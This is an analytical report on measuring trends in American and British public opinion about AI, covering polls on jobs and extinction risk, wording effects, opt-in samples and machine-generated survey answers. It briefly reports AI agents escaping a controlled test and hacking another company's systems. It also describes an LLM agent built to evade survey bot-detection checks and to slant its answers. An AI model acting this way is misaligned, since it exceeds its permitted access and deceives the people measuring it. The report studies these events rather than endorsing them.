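Opinion of AI became more negative while more people were using it. Chatbot use has grown substantially since the summer of 2024, and about a quarter of American adults now use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The exact growth is uncertain because Pew changed the question in 2026 and had previously asked only people who had heard of chatbots. Gallup's respondents also rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI than respondents had two years before. As with nanotechnology, approval didn't grow with familiarity. People who use AI regularly are much more positive, though. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. This may only mean that enthusiasts start using AI first.

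More people now expect AI to reduce jobs, according to three of the fixed-wording series. Pew found that 71% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose 12 points. In Gallup's survey, which asks about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In a fourth series, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected fewer jobs in February, about the same as the previous September.

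These fears are mostly about other people's jobs. According to YouGov, 35% of American workers worried in July 2023 that they would lose their own job or some of their hours to AI, and the share was the same in June 2025. Over the last ten months of that period, the share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%. The national forecasts moved in the opposite direction, and YouGov doesn't explain the drop. Surveys should ask about people's own jobs as well as the country's to find out whether they feel threatened by AI at work.

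The main series from Latin America is also about jobs, and changes in the question's wording may explain some of its apparent trend. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers of 48,403 people in 16 countries to the Latinobarómetro survey in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. The survey asked in 2017 whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created, in 2018 whether robots would take the respondent's job or a relative's, and in 2020 and 2023 only about the respondent's own job within ten years. Fear of job loss appears to peak in 2018, when about 84% agreed, then drop in 2020 and partly recover by 2023.

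Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four questions as equivalent in their models, but acknowledge that the mention of relatives may have inflated the 2018 figure. That figure is also doubtful because nobody strongly disagreed in 2018, whereas more than 12% did in each later wave. Among thousands of respondents, somebody would have chosen that answer if it had been available in the same form. The 2018 peak is probably an artefact, and only the rise between 2020 and 2023, when the questions were almost the same, is reasonable evidence of a change. For Britain, Cremaschi and colleagues cite a 2024 government tracking survey in which more than 70% of people were concerned about unemployment caused by AI.

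### Extinction and loss of control

Polls about the most extreme risks give very different figures, even when pollsters conduct them within a few months of each other.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In September, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams added these three figures together for its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

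| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI could get out of control | 62% of voters |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Risk is at least moderate | 63% |
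| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures are consistent with each other. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully deny that it is likely, call it a moderate risk, and be very concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The percentages are higher for questions that require a weaker belief. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises YouGov's question because "how concerned are you about the possibility" can refer to how probable the outcome is or how terrible it would be. Quinnipiac's question has the same ambiguity, so its 73% is poor evidence that most Americans expect a catastrophe. It also isn't evidence of a rise, because the release gives no earlier figure.

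Concern about extinction also has little effect on most people's politics. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while about 2% thought extinction likely and did name it.

The trends are harder to reconcile than the levels. Reuters/Ipsos found about the same share of voters saying that AI could get out of control in October 2026 as in August 2025. YouGov has a longer record on extinction. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November and found 43%. YouGov reports that the share had dropped to 37% by March 2025 and was back at 43% in June. Concern was thus slightly lower in June 2025 than in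 April 2023, but a comparison starting in March 2025 would show a six-point rise.

The recent growth in concern in YouGov's series is among liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This is compatible with a flat result from Reuters/Ipsos if most of the liberal increase came before August 2025, or if people who already thought AI could get out of control became more concerned about what would follow. Without yearly figures for liberals, both explanations are guesses. The two polls don't show that Americans in general are rapidly becoming more afraid of extinction.

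### Comparing before and after

A researcher can test whether an event changed opinion by asking the same question before and after it and measuring the difference in the answers. But opinion may already have been changing before the event, as with the nuclear power surveys around Fukushima.

There are two common ways to estimate what would have happened anyway. With several earlier waves, the researcher can extend the existing trend and measure how far the new result departs from it. The alternative is to find a comparison group that the event didn't reach:

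effect = (change in the group the event reached) – (change in the comparison group)

This comparison works only if the two groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the event. A good comparison group is hard to find for national news about AI, because people who missed the news probably pay less attention to AI in general, and their opinions may change for different reasons.

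A small study at Harvard University avoids part of the problem by taking its two measurements about an hour apart. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave an audience the same questions before and after a talk in March 2026. The speaker was Soares, who argues in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

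Of roughly 180 people present, 89 gave answers both times that could be matched. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

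Answers changed most among people new to the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The event almost certainly caused the shift in answers, because so little time passed. It is less clear whether it changed beliefs, since people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously, and nobody asked them again a month later. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. The study shows that a clear argument can change interested people's answers in an hour, but it offers no basis for estimating how the public would react to a news story.

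### Measuring every day

Yearly surveys can't show in which month opinion changed. Jones's daily survey is meant to fix this. Every day, software recruits 11 new respondents from about 90,000 eligible Americans on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, then publishes the answers and updates a chart. The interviews cost about four dollars a day, including fees. By the end of May 2026, the survey had collected 8,551 answers.

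Eleven answers a day are far too few for a reliable daily figure. The published comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a single day's average has a margin of error of about one point either way. For 30 days combined, or 330 answers, the margin is about 0.18. Jones reports much narrower intervals for his monthly averages, about 0.05 either way, which are hard to reconcile with so few answers. The main finding still holds with the wider margin, because support fell by 0.53 points between the first 30 days and the last 30, and the margin on that change is about 0.25.

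Daily interviews let a researcher choose which dates to compare after something has happened. Jones fitted two straight lines to the series and estimated from the data where they met. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 points a year. The standard error on the date is 19 days, so the turn could have come at any time from mid-March to late May. The method also assumes an abrupt change, and a gradual one over half a year would produce a similar date. The estimate therefore doesn't justify looking for a particular event on 18 April.

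Respondents can explain their choice in a few sentences, which provides some evidence about their reasons. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity grew more than sixfold per year. Other surveys suggest the same concern. Birnbaum reports that 65% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Common Dreams describes an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Part of the recent shift against AI may therefore have little to do with the dangers that AI safety researchers study. A repeated survey that measures only general support would not distinguish dislike of data centres from fear of extinction.

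Jones also found that Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their party is in charge. The fall in Republican concern in Pew's surveys fits this explanation. Researchers could test it properly if control of the government switched parties again.

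### Age, period and cohort

Concern about AI can rise in an age group for three kinds of reason. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from events that influence everyone at the time, and a cohort effect from being born in a particular generation. If young people are more concerned about AI now than young people were in 2021, they may have reacted to recent events, or a more sceptical generation may have replaced the previous one.

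The three effects are impossible to separate completely by statistics alone, because a person's birth year is always the survey year minus their age. Suppose a model predicts concern as

a × age + p × year + c × birth year

If a, p and c are the model's coefficients on age, survey year and birth year, replacing them with a + k, p – k and c + k gives exactly the same predictions for any number k, since k × age – k × year + k × (year – age) is zero. Interviewing more people doesn't show which coefficients are right, so the researcher has to add an assumption, for example that growing five years older has little effect on views of AI.

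Pew's figures still rule out some explanations, including that concern rose among adults under 30 only because new people entered the age group. The share of them who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026. In three years, about a quarter of the group turns 30 and is replaced by new 18-to-20-year-olds. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, then 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited. That is implausible, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

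Before 2023, concern grew by 11 to 18 points in all four age groups within two years. Neither growing two years older nor generational replacement can explain that, so something happened in that period that affected nearly everyone. Since then, the young and the late-middle-aged have moved in opposite directions. An event can cause that only if the two groups experienced it differently. For instance, the young may be reacting to AI at school or in a difficult job market, but Pew's yearly averages can't confirm this.

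Separate data from the daily survey support the finding about the young. Jones estimates that support fell 0.092 points less per year for each additional decade of age. In 2018, by contrast, Zhang and Dafoe found older Americans less supportive of developing AI than younger ones. The surveys worded their questions differently, but wording affects gaps between age groups within a survey less than it affects overall levels, so the reversal is probably real.

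### Did ChatGPT make people more worried?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, between the two main AIMS waves and shortly before the largest jump in Pew's series. In Britain, YouGov (2023) also reports a ten-point increase, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. A sudden rise after years of earlier waves is better evidence than a difference between two waves, and a rise in two countries makes a purely American cause unlikely.

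It is less certain that ChatGPT itself caused the rise. Pew ran its 2022 wave in mid-December, about two weeks after the release, and concern stood at 38%, one point higher than a year earlier. The increase came over the following months, when people were trying the chatbot but also hearing many warnings about AI. In March 2023, leading academics and executives called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and in May, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The second AIMS wave began in April, between the two, and Pew's next wave came after both.

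Jones's surveys would have been ideal for separating the effects of the release from those of the warnings, but the weekly series ended in April 2022 and the daily one began two years later. The evidence therefore supports the broad claim that the arrival of chatbots and the debate that followed made Americans and Britons more worried about AI. It doesn't show how much of the worry came from using or seeing the product and how much from the warnings.

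### Did the incidents and warnings of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, and the heads of major AI companies called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls. If such events change public opinion quickly, the autumn polls should show it.

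Polls that kept the same wording have found little change so far. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 people in each wave and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on that 3-point change would be about 4.6 points. The October result on AI getting out of control was also about the same as it had been more than a year earlier.

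YouGov's headlines, by contrast, report rising concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links the British result to that week's warnings. Rising concern in Britain would be useful evidence, because American party politics is a less likely cause there. But a poll taken in the week of a warning measures the immediate reaction. The importance Americans attached to nuclear weapons jumped after the September 2001 attacks but fell back within two years, and concern about AI may do the same.

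The party differences are also hard to explain as a simple effect of the news. In the American poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Conservatives could read about the hack and the resignation as easily as liberals, yet their concern about extinction was no higher than in 2023. Perhaps they had other reasons to discount the warnings, or liberals' concern had already risen before the summer. There was already a party gap on a similar question in March, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race rather than AI in particular, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The size of the gap also depends on the question. CBS News concluded from a YouGov poll in the same week of September that views of AI don't closely follow age or partisanship.

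In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, the kind of danger the incidents involved. The CBS News poll found the same order. Neither question has an earlier wave, so the share who chose autonomous agents may have been lower before July.

At most, these polls show that the incidents had no large effect on Americans' general view of AI within a few weeks. They could all have missed a modest effect of three or four points, and opinion may take longer to react, as it seems to have done after ChatGPT. Pew's last wave ended on 28 June, just before the incidents, so it is a good baseline for the next one. Using data only up to May, Jones forecast that average support would be 0.01 in December 2026 if the existing decline continued. A month of his interviews has a margin of error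 of about 0.17 points, so if December's average is below about –0.16, support will have fallen faster than the old trend predicted, and the events of the summer and autumn will be an obvious possible cause.

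## How far can the trends be trusted?

A margin of error accounts only for chance differences between samples. Even with a large sample, a trend in opinion about AI can be wrong because the question changed, because "AI" came to mean something else, because many respondents had no opinion to report, or because some respondents were not who they claimed to be.

### Wording and the middle option

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys from that year to see whether Americans' negative view of AI depends on how pollsters ask about it. All five used probability samples and had published questions. In every one, more people were negative than positive. Three of the five show how much the answer options matter.

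| Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 43 points |
| Gallup, May: more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | 30 points |
| Quinnipiac University, March: more harm or more good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 21 points |

The same side leads each time, but its lead varies by a factor of two. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask about nearly the same thing. If their questions were otherwise equivalent, removing the middle option would have added 16 points to the negative side and 25 to the positive side, which suggests that people in the middle lean slightly toward optimism. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac interviews by telephone and asks about people's own lives.

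Roser also notes that in Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. When one of the numbers in a ratio is small, a small change in that number shifts the ratio a lot. If 11% of people had been excited in 2026 instead of 9%, the ratio would have been 4.7 instead of 5.8.

A middle option also affects how a trend looks. When concern in Pew's series rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the middle group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. On balance, most of the new concern came from people who had been equally concerned and excited, and their views may have changed only slightly. To find out, a pollster can ask people in the middle which way they lean, or leave out the middle option for a random half of the sample.

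### Pew's change of wording

In 2021, Pew told respondents that "artificial intelligence computer programs" are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how the increased use of such programs made them feel. From December 2022, Pew dropped this definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The tables in Pew Research Center (2026) show all six waves as one trend, with the old wording in a footnote.

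The comparison between 2021 and 2022 is unreliable because the wording changed. Concern was 37% under the old wording and 38% under the new one, which dropped the harmless examples from the definition. Opinion may hardly have changed. But if those examples had reassured people, dropping them would have raised the figure, and real concern might have fallen. If the new wording instead lowered the figure, it might have hidden a real rise.

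The large jump between 2022 and 2023 can be trusted because the two waves used identical wording. Concern rose 13 to 16 points in every age group over that period, so the conclusion that something affected nearly everyone doesn't depend on the 2021 wave. Saying that concern has risen 14 points since December 2022 is easier to defend than saying it has risen 15 since 2021.

Pew could have measured the break with a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different wordings. When a pollster does this in the wave where the wording changes, the experiment forms a bridge between the old series and the new one. The two halves differ only by chance, so any larger gap between their answers comes from the wording. The pollster can then add up two changes, each measured with constant wording:

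total change = (old wording in the bridge wave – old wording in the first wave) + (new wording in the last wave – new wording in the bridge wave)

Suppose Pew had split its December 2022 sample, and 41% of the half who answered the old question were more concerned, compared with 38% of the half who answered the new one. The total change from 2021 to 2026 would then be (41 – 37) + (52 – 38), or 18 points instead of 15.

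A bridge needs a large sample because each wording goes to only half the respondents. Pew's 2026 wave had 3,488 respondents and a published margin of 1.8 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.2. If Pew had split that wave between two wordings, the margin on the difference between them would have been about 3.6 points, so the bridge would have detected a large break but might have missed a small one.

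Running the experiment now would be a poor substitute for running it in 2021, because a definition of AI that mentions speech recognition may have influenced people then more than it would influence people who use a chatbot every day.

### What people think "AI" means

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, most Americans thought that virtual assistants and driverless cars used AI, but most didn't think Google's search engine did. Pew's 2021 survey asked about driverless cars and police use of facial recognition (NHPR, *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars*, 2022). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) draws on its report "Americans and AI 2026: Chatbots, Smart Devices and Views on Impact". Survey topics show what pollsters had in mind, and respondents may have been thinking of something else, but both groups' ideas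 of AI probably changed in the same direction.

A split-ballot bridge can't measure changes in what people understand by "AI", because both halves of the sample are interviewed at the same time. The remedy is still to ask about one fixed use or ability in every wave, alongside the general question.

Whether a change in what people mean by "AI" counts as an error depends on the purpose. A legislator who wants to know how voters feel about AI as it now exists can use the latest figure without adjusting for what the word meant to people in 2021.

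### People without an opinion

Many people answer survey questions about subjects they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between surveys, but answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer interval should have produced more disagreement. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that the others were answering more or less at random.

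His reasoning applies to the invented panel from earlier in the report, in which 200 of 1,000 people changed their answer about AI between January and July. Perhaps 600 people have fixed opinions and 400 choose between the two answers at random each time. Half of those 400 happen to repeat their first answer, and the other 200 switch. Alternatively, all 1,000 people have real opinions, and each has a 20% chance of changing sides in any six months.

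These two explanations fit the first two waves equally well, but they predict different results for a third wave the following January. With coin-tossing, 20% of people would again differ from their first answer. With real changes of mind, 32% would differ, because a person's third answer differs from their first if they switch in exactly one of the two intervals (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Converse's critics argue that vague questions can produce the same pattern among people who do have opinions, and the reanalysis that Hillygus and Snell cite partly supports them. Both explanations have much the same effect on a tracking survey. If 40% of answers are random, a real 10-point change among the other respondents shows up as only 6 points overall.

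When a question asks whether they agree with a statement, people without an opinion tend to say yes rather than answer at random. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It may be why some people in the AIMS survey agreed both that AI is likely to cause extinction and that humanity will be able to control it. To test for acquiescence, a pollster can give half the sample the opposite statement. If 48% of one half agree that extinction is likely and 60% of the other half agree that it is unlikely, the shares add up to more than 100%, so at least some people would agree with either statement.

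If the same share of people acquiesced in every wave, acquiescence would not affect the trend. But that share probably shrinks as people hear more about a subject and form views. In AIMS, this would have lowered agreement between 2021 and 2023, yet agreement that AI may be harmful rose. Acquiescence is therefore unlikely to explain that rise.

A "don't know" option lets people without an opinion say so. In Pew's 2026 survey, 14% chose "not sure" when asked how AI would affect the number of jobs. The question about concern and excitement had no such option, and only 1% left it blank. The questions differ, but some of the 37% who said they were equally concerned and excited probably had no view of AI.

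Recording "not sure" answers separately also shows whether a trend comes from unsure people making up their minds. The share who expected fewer jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, while the share who weren't sure fell by only two. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 77% to 83%, so most of the change came from people who already had a view.

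### Opt-in samples

*Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (Undark, 2024) reports that an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov in December 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". A month later, Pew repeated the question with the same wording and format on its probability-based panel of adults recruited by post. In Pew's sample of 5,140, 3% of people under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

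The most likely explanation is bogus respondents, the term Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) uses for people who click through surveys as fast as they can for the reward. Many of them seem to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero.

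Bogus answers do the most damage to estimates of rare opinions. If b is the share of bogus respondents and q is the share of them who say yes, then

observed share = (1 – b) × true share + b × q

If 10% of respondents are bogus and say yes half the time, a true share of 50% stays at 50%, but a true share of 2% becomes 6.8%. This is one reason opt-in polls can predict close elections well but measure Holocaust denial badly. In AI surveys, bogus respondents are most likely to distort the figures for small groups with extreme views, such as people who think extinction is almost certain.

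A constant share of bogus answers distorts the measured level of opinion but not the direction of a trend, while a changing share can create a false trend. Suppose 10% of people hold some view, half of bogus answers endorse it, and the bogus share rises from 5% in one wave to 15% in the next. The observed figure rises from 12% to 16% although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by including a question like the submarine one in every wave.

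This problem matters for AI because the clearest recent change is among young adults, the group for which opt-in polls are least reliable. Pew and Gallup, which recruit their panels at random, both found growing concern among adults under 30, so the evidence for that change doesn't depend on opt-in polls. The opt-in trends from YouGov and AIMS deserve more caution, especially for young adults, although their national figures mostly match Pew's in showing a rise in concern by 2023.

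### Machine-generated answers

Bogus survey responses used to come from people in a hurry or simple programs that clicked at random. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a language model can imitate a real respondent much more convincingly. He built an agent that read each survey page, answered as an invented person of a given age, education, income and party, and kept track of its earlier answers. It also typed at a human speed, with spelling mistakes to match the invented person's education.

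Westwood gave the agent 20 standard questions for catching inattentive or automated respondents, asking each one 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and language models the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time. It also declined nearly all tasks that would be easy for a machine but suspicious in a person, such as quoting the Constitution from memory.

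Adding a single sentence was enough to slant the agent's answers. It normally named China as America's main military rival in 86% of runs, but this fell to 12% when it was instructed never to say anything negative about China. Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 slanted answers would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents each. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per fake response.

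Those polls were nearly tied, so a small number of fake responses could reverse them. A trend in worry about AI would take more effort to fake. If 500 of 1,000 real respondents are worried, an attacker would have to add 111 fakes, all claiming to be worried, to raise the figure from 50% to 55%. At five cents each, the fakes would still cost less than six dollars. It would be harder to obtain 111 accounts that the survey company will accept and invite.

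The main objection in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) is that finishing one survey from a link doesn't show that an agent can remain undetected in a managed panel, where companies check devices, keep long records of each member and look for unusual patterns. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his central claims. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, the survey website that Jones uses for his daily series, and another used to advise it.

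Prolific also paid for a study of how common machine answers are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text probably written by a machine. The figure was 16% for 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small paid tasks. Prolific's detection tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 by humans. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine the tool.

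*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because the researchers published their materials and tested real people in person for comparison. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that caught AI agents without often flagging humans. Some check for unnatural typing. Others hide an instruction in transparent text, which an agent will read but a person won't see. The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

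| Source of respondents | Number | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These figures are not exact counts of machines, because some people also fail the tests by pasting text or looking up answers. Prolific's rate doesn't differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. The audit's tests caught every autonomous agent that ran on an expanded version of Westwood's prompt, so his claim that current methods can't detect such agents no longer holds. But contamination on some platforms is far too high to ignore.

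The designer of one agent knew all five tests in advance and refined the agent until it was never caught, although it didn't attempt one of them. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, but paid only one dollar. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living this way, but a government or company that wanted to shift opinion figures wouldn't need to make a profit. For them, 111 such responses would cost about $700, not counting the accounts.

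Machine answers may be a particular problem for surveys about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the suspected machine answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. If agents generally give friendlier answers about AI, a growing number of them would raise measured support. Jones found support falling on Prolific, so agents are an unlikely cause of that trend, though an attacker could instruct them to answer either way.

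Real people also use chatbots to write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Chatbot use could affect the explanations that Jones collects, in which mentions of water and electricity have multiplied. Some of that increase might come from the way chatbots phrase things, so it would be worth checking whether it also appears among people who typed their answers themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes, which would allow such a check.

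The safest way to keep machine respondents out of a survey is to choose whom to contact instead of letting people sign up. Westwood thinks samples drawn from postal addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes a similar case for long-running national surveys that draw fresh samples and interview people face to face, where machine respondents are practically impossible. Such surveys cost far more, so a reasonable compromise is to run a cheap online tracker often and check it against a probability sample once or twice a year.

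Some companies replace respondents with language models to save money. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a test in which such models missed the real figures for President Trump's approval and for voting intention by 4 to 23 points, and almost never answered "don't know". The method is especially unsuitable for tracking, because a model trained on last year's text can't reflect a change in opinion last month.

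### Sponsors and selective releases

Prolific's study is one example of a survey whose sponsor has an interest in the result. Many surveys about AI have such sponsors, including campaign groups that want stricter regulation and companies that want less of it. These sponsors can mislead without falsifying anything. A campaign group can ask whether AI companies should have to prove that their products are safe, and a company can ask whether America should let China overtake it in AI. Each may get the answer it wants from a large majority of the same people. A sponsor can also put a frightening news story before the main question, or ask 30 questions and publish only the five whose answers best support its position.

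Selective release is even more effective with trends. Suppose a group polls 1,000 people every month for a year, with a design effect of 1.5, and opinion never changes. The highest and lowest months will still differ by about 6 points on average, by chance alone. By comparing only those two months in a press release, the group can report a surge or a collapse using correct numbers.

Even with only three monthly polls of that size, the highest and lowest results will differ by about 3 points by chance. The Harris poll for Just Capital, an American non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, is a good example of how to report such differences. It asks about AI monthly, and its figures shifted slightly between August and October 2026. The poll's write-up describes the shifts as not significant, although a sponsor seeking publicity could have presented them as a trend.

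Readers can protect themselves by looking for the full questionnaire, with the questions in their original order, and the results of every wave since the series began. All five surveys in Roser's comparison publish their full wording and results. A sponsor could go further by announcing the questions and release dates before the interviews, or by letting an opponent write half the questions.

### AI SHARE and the call for standard questions

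The AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE) makes it easier to compare polls from different sponsors. The database collects about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. It sorts them by subject, method and population, so a researcher can check whether a surprising figure comes from unusual wording. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built it with partners at three other American universities, and Dreksler and colleagues used it for their review of public opinion.

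Questions that pollsters asked only once don't form a trend, even when a database collects them. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, another collection, contains 1,785 questions and sorts similar ones into 37 groups, none of which covers more than six dates. The group on concern about extinction has three questions from two organisations on three dates, all in one country. Questions in the same group may also differ in wording, so even these short series can contain breaks like Pew's.

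*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind AI SHARE, therefore calls on governments and research institutions to pay for regular, standardised tracking. The team's earlier review also calls for validated measures, meaning sets of questions that researchers have tested to make sure they measure what they are supposed to. Tracking also needs large samples. YouGov's twice-yearly question about the automation of people's own work, one of the few existing trackers, reaches only 460 to 568 American workers per wave, so a change of less than about 7 points could be due to chance.

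Standard questions can become outdated. A committee in 2021 might have approved a question that defined AI as software that recognises speech and pictures, and that question would now measure opinion about a minor part of the subject. A standard tracker would need a few questions that never change, others that its designers update on a fixed schedule, and a split-ballot bridge at every update.

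## How are respondents sorted into groups, and how are the groups followed over time?

Even a good standard question gives only one national percentage per wave, so the results don't show which opinions the same people hold. Suppose that 50% of people want the law to require safety tests for AI systems, and 50% want the government to spend more on AI safety. Those percentages could mean that half the public supports a bill that does both, if these are the same people, or that nobody wants the whole bill, if they are different people.

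Researchers sort respondents into segments, groups with similar patterns of answers. The practice is common in marketing and public health, where campaigners want a different message for each audience. *Communicating ocean and human health connections*, a research agenda for environmental communicators, calls addressing a general public a losing strategy. Legislators can use segments to see who would support or oppose a policy and what else those people want.

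### Sorting by rule

The simplest method is to sort respondents by a rule, as George Gaskell and his colleagues did with the European biotechnology surveys. Respondents said whether they found an application useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and three patterns of answers defined the main groups.

| | Useful | Risky | Morally acceptable | Worth encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
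| Supporters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponents | No | Yes | No | No |

A researcher who asked only about risk would group risk-tolerant supporters with opponents, although the two want opposite policies. The same could happen with AI, because someone may think frontier systems are dangerous and still want companies to build them.

Anyone can check a rule like this and apply it unchanged in the next wave. But four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways, so the researcher has to decide what to do with the other 13 combinations. Rules are also sensitive to unreliable answers. If people repeat each answer 90% of the time, only about 66% will repeat all four (0.9⁴), and the other third will seem to have changed their pattern even if their views haven't changed.

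### Cluster analysis

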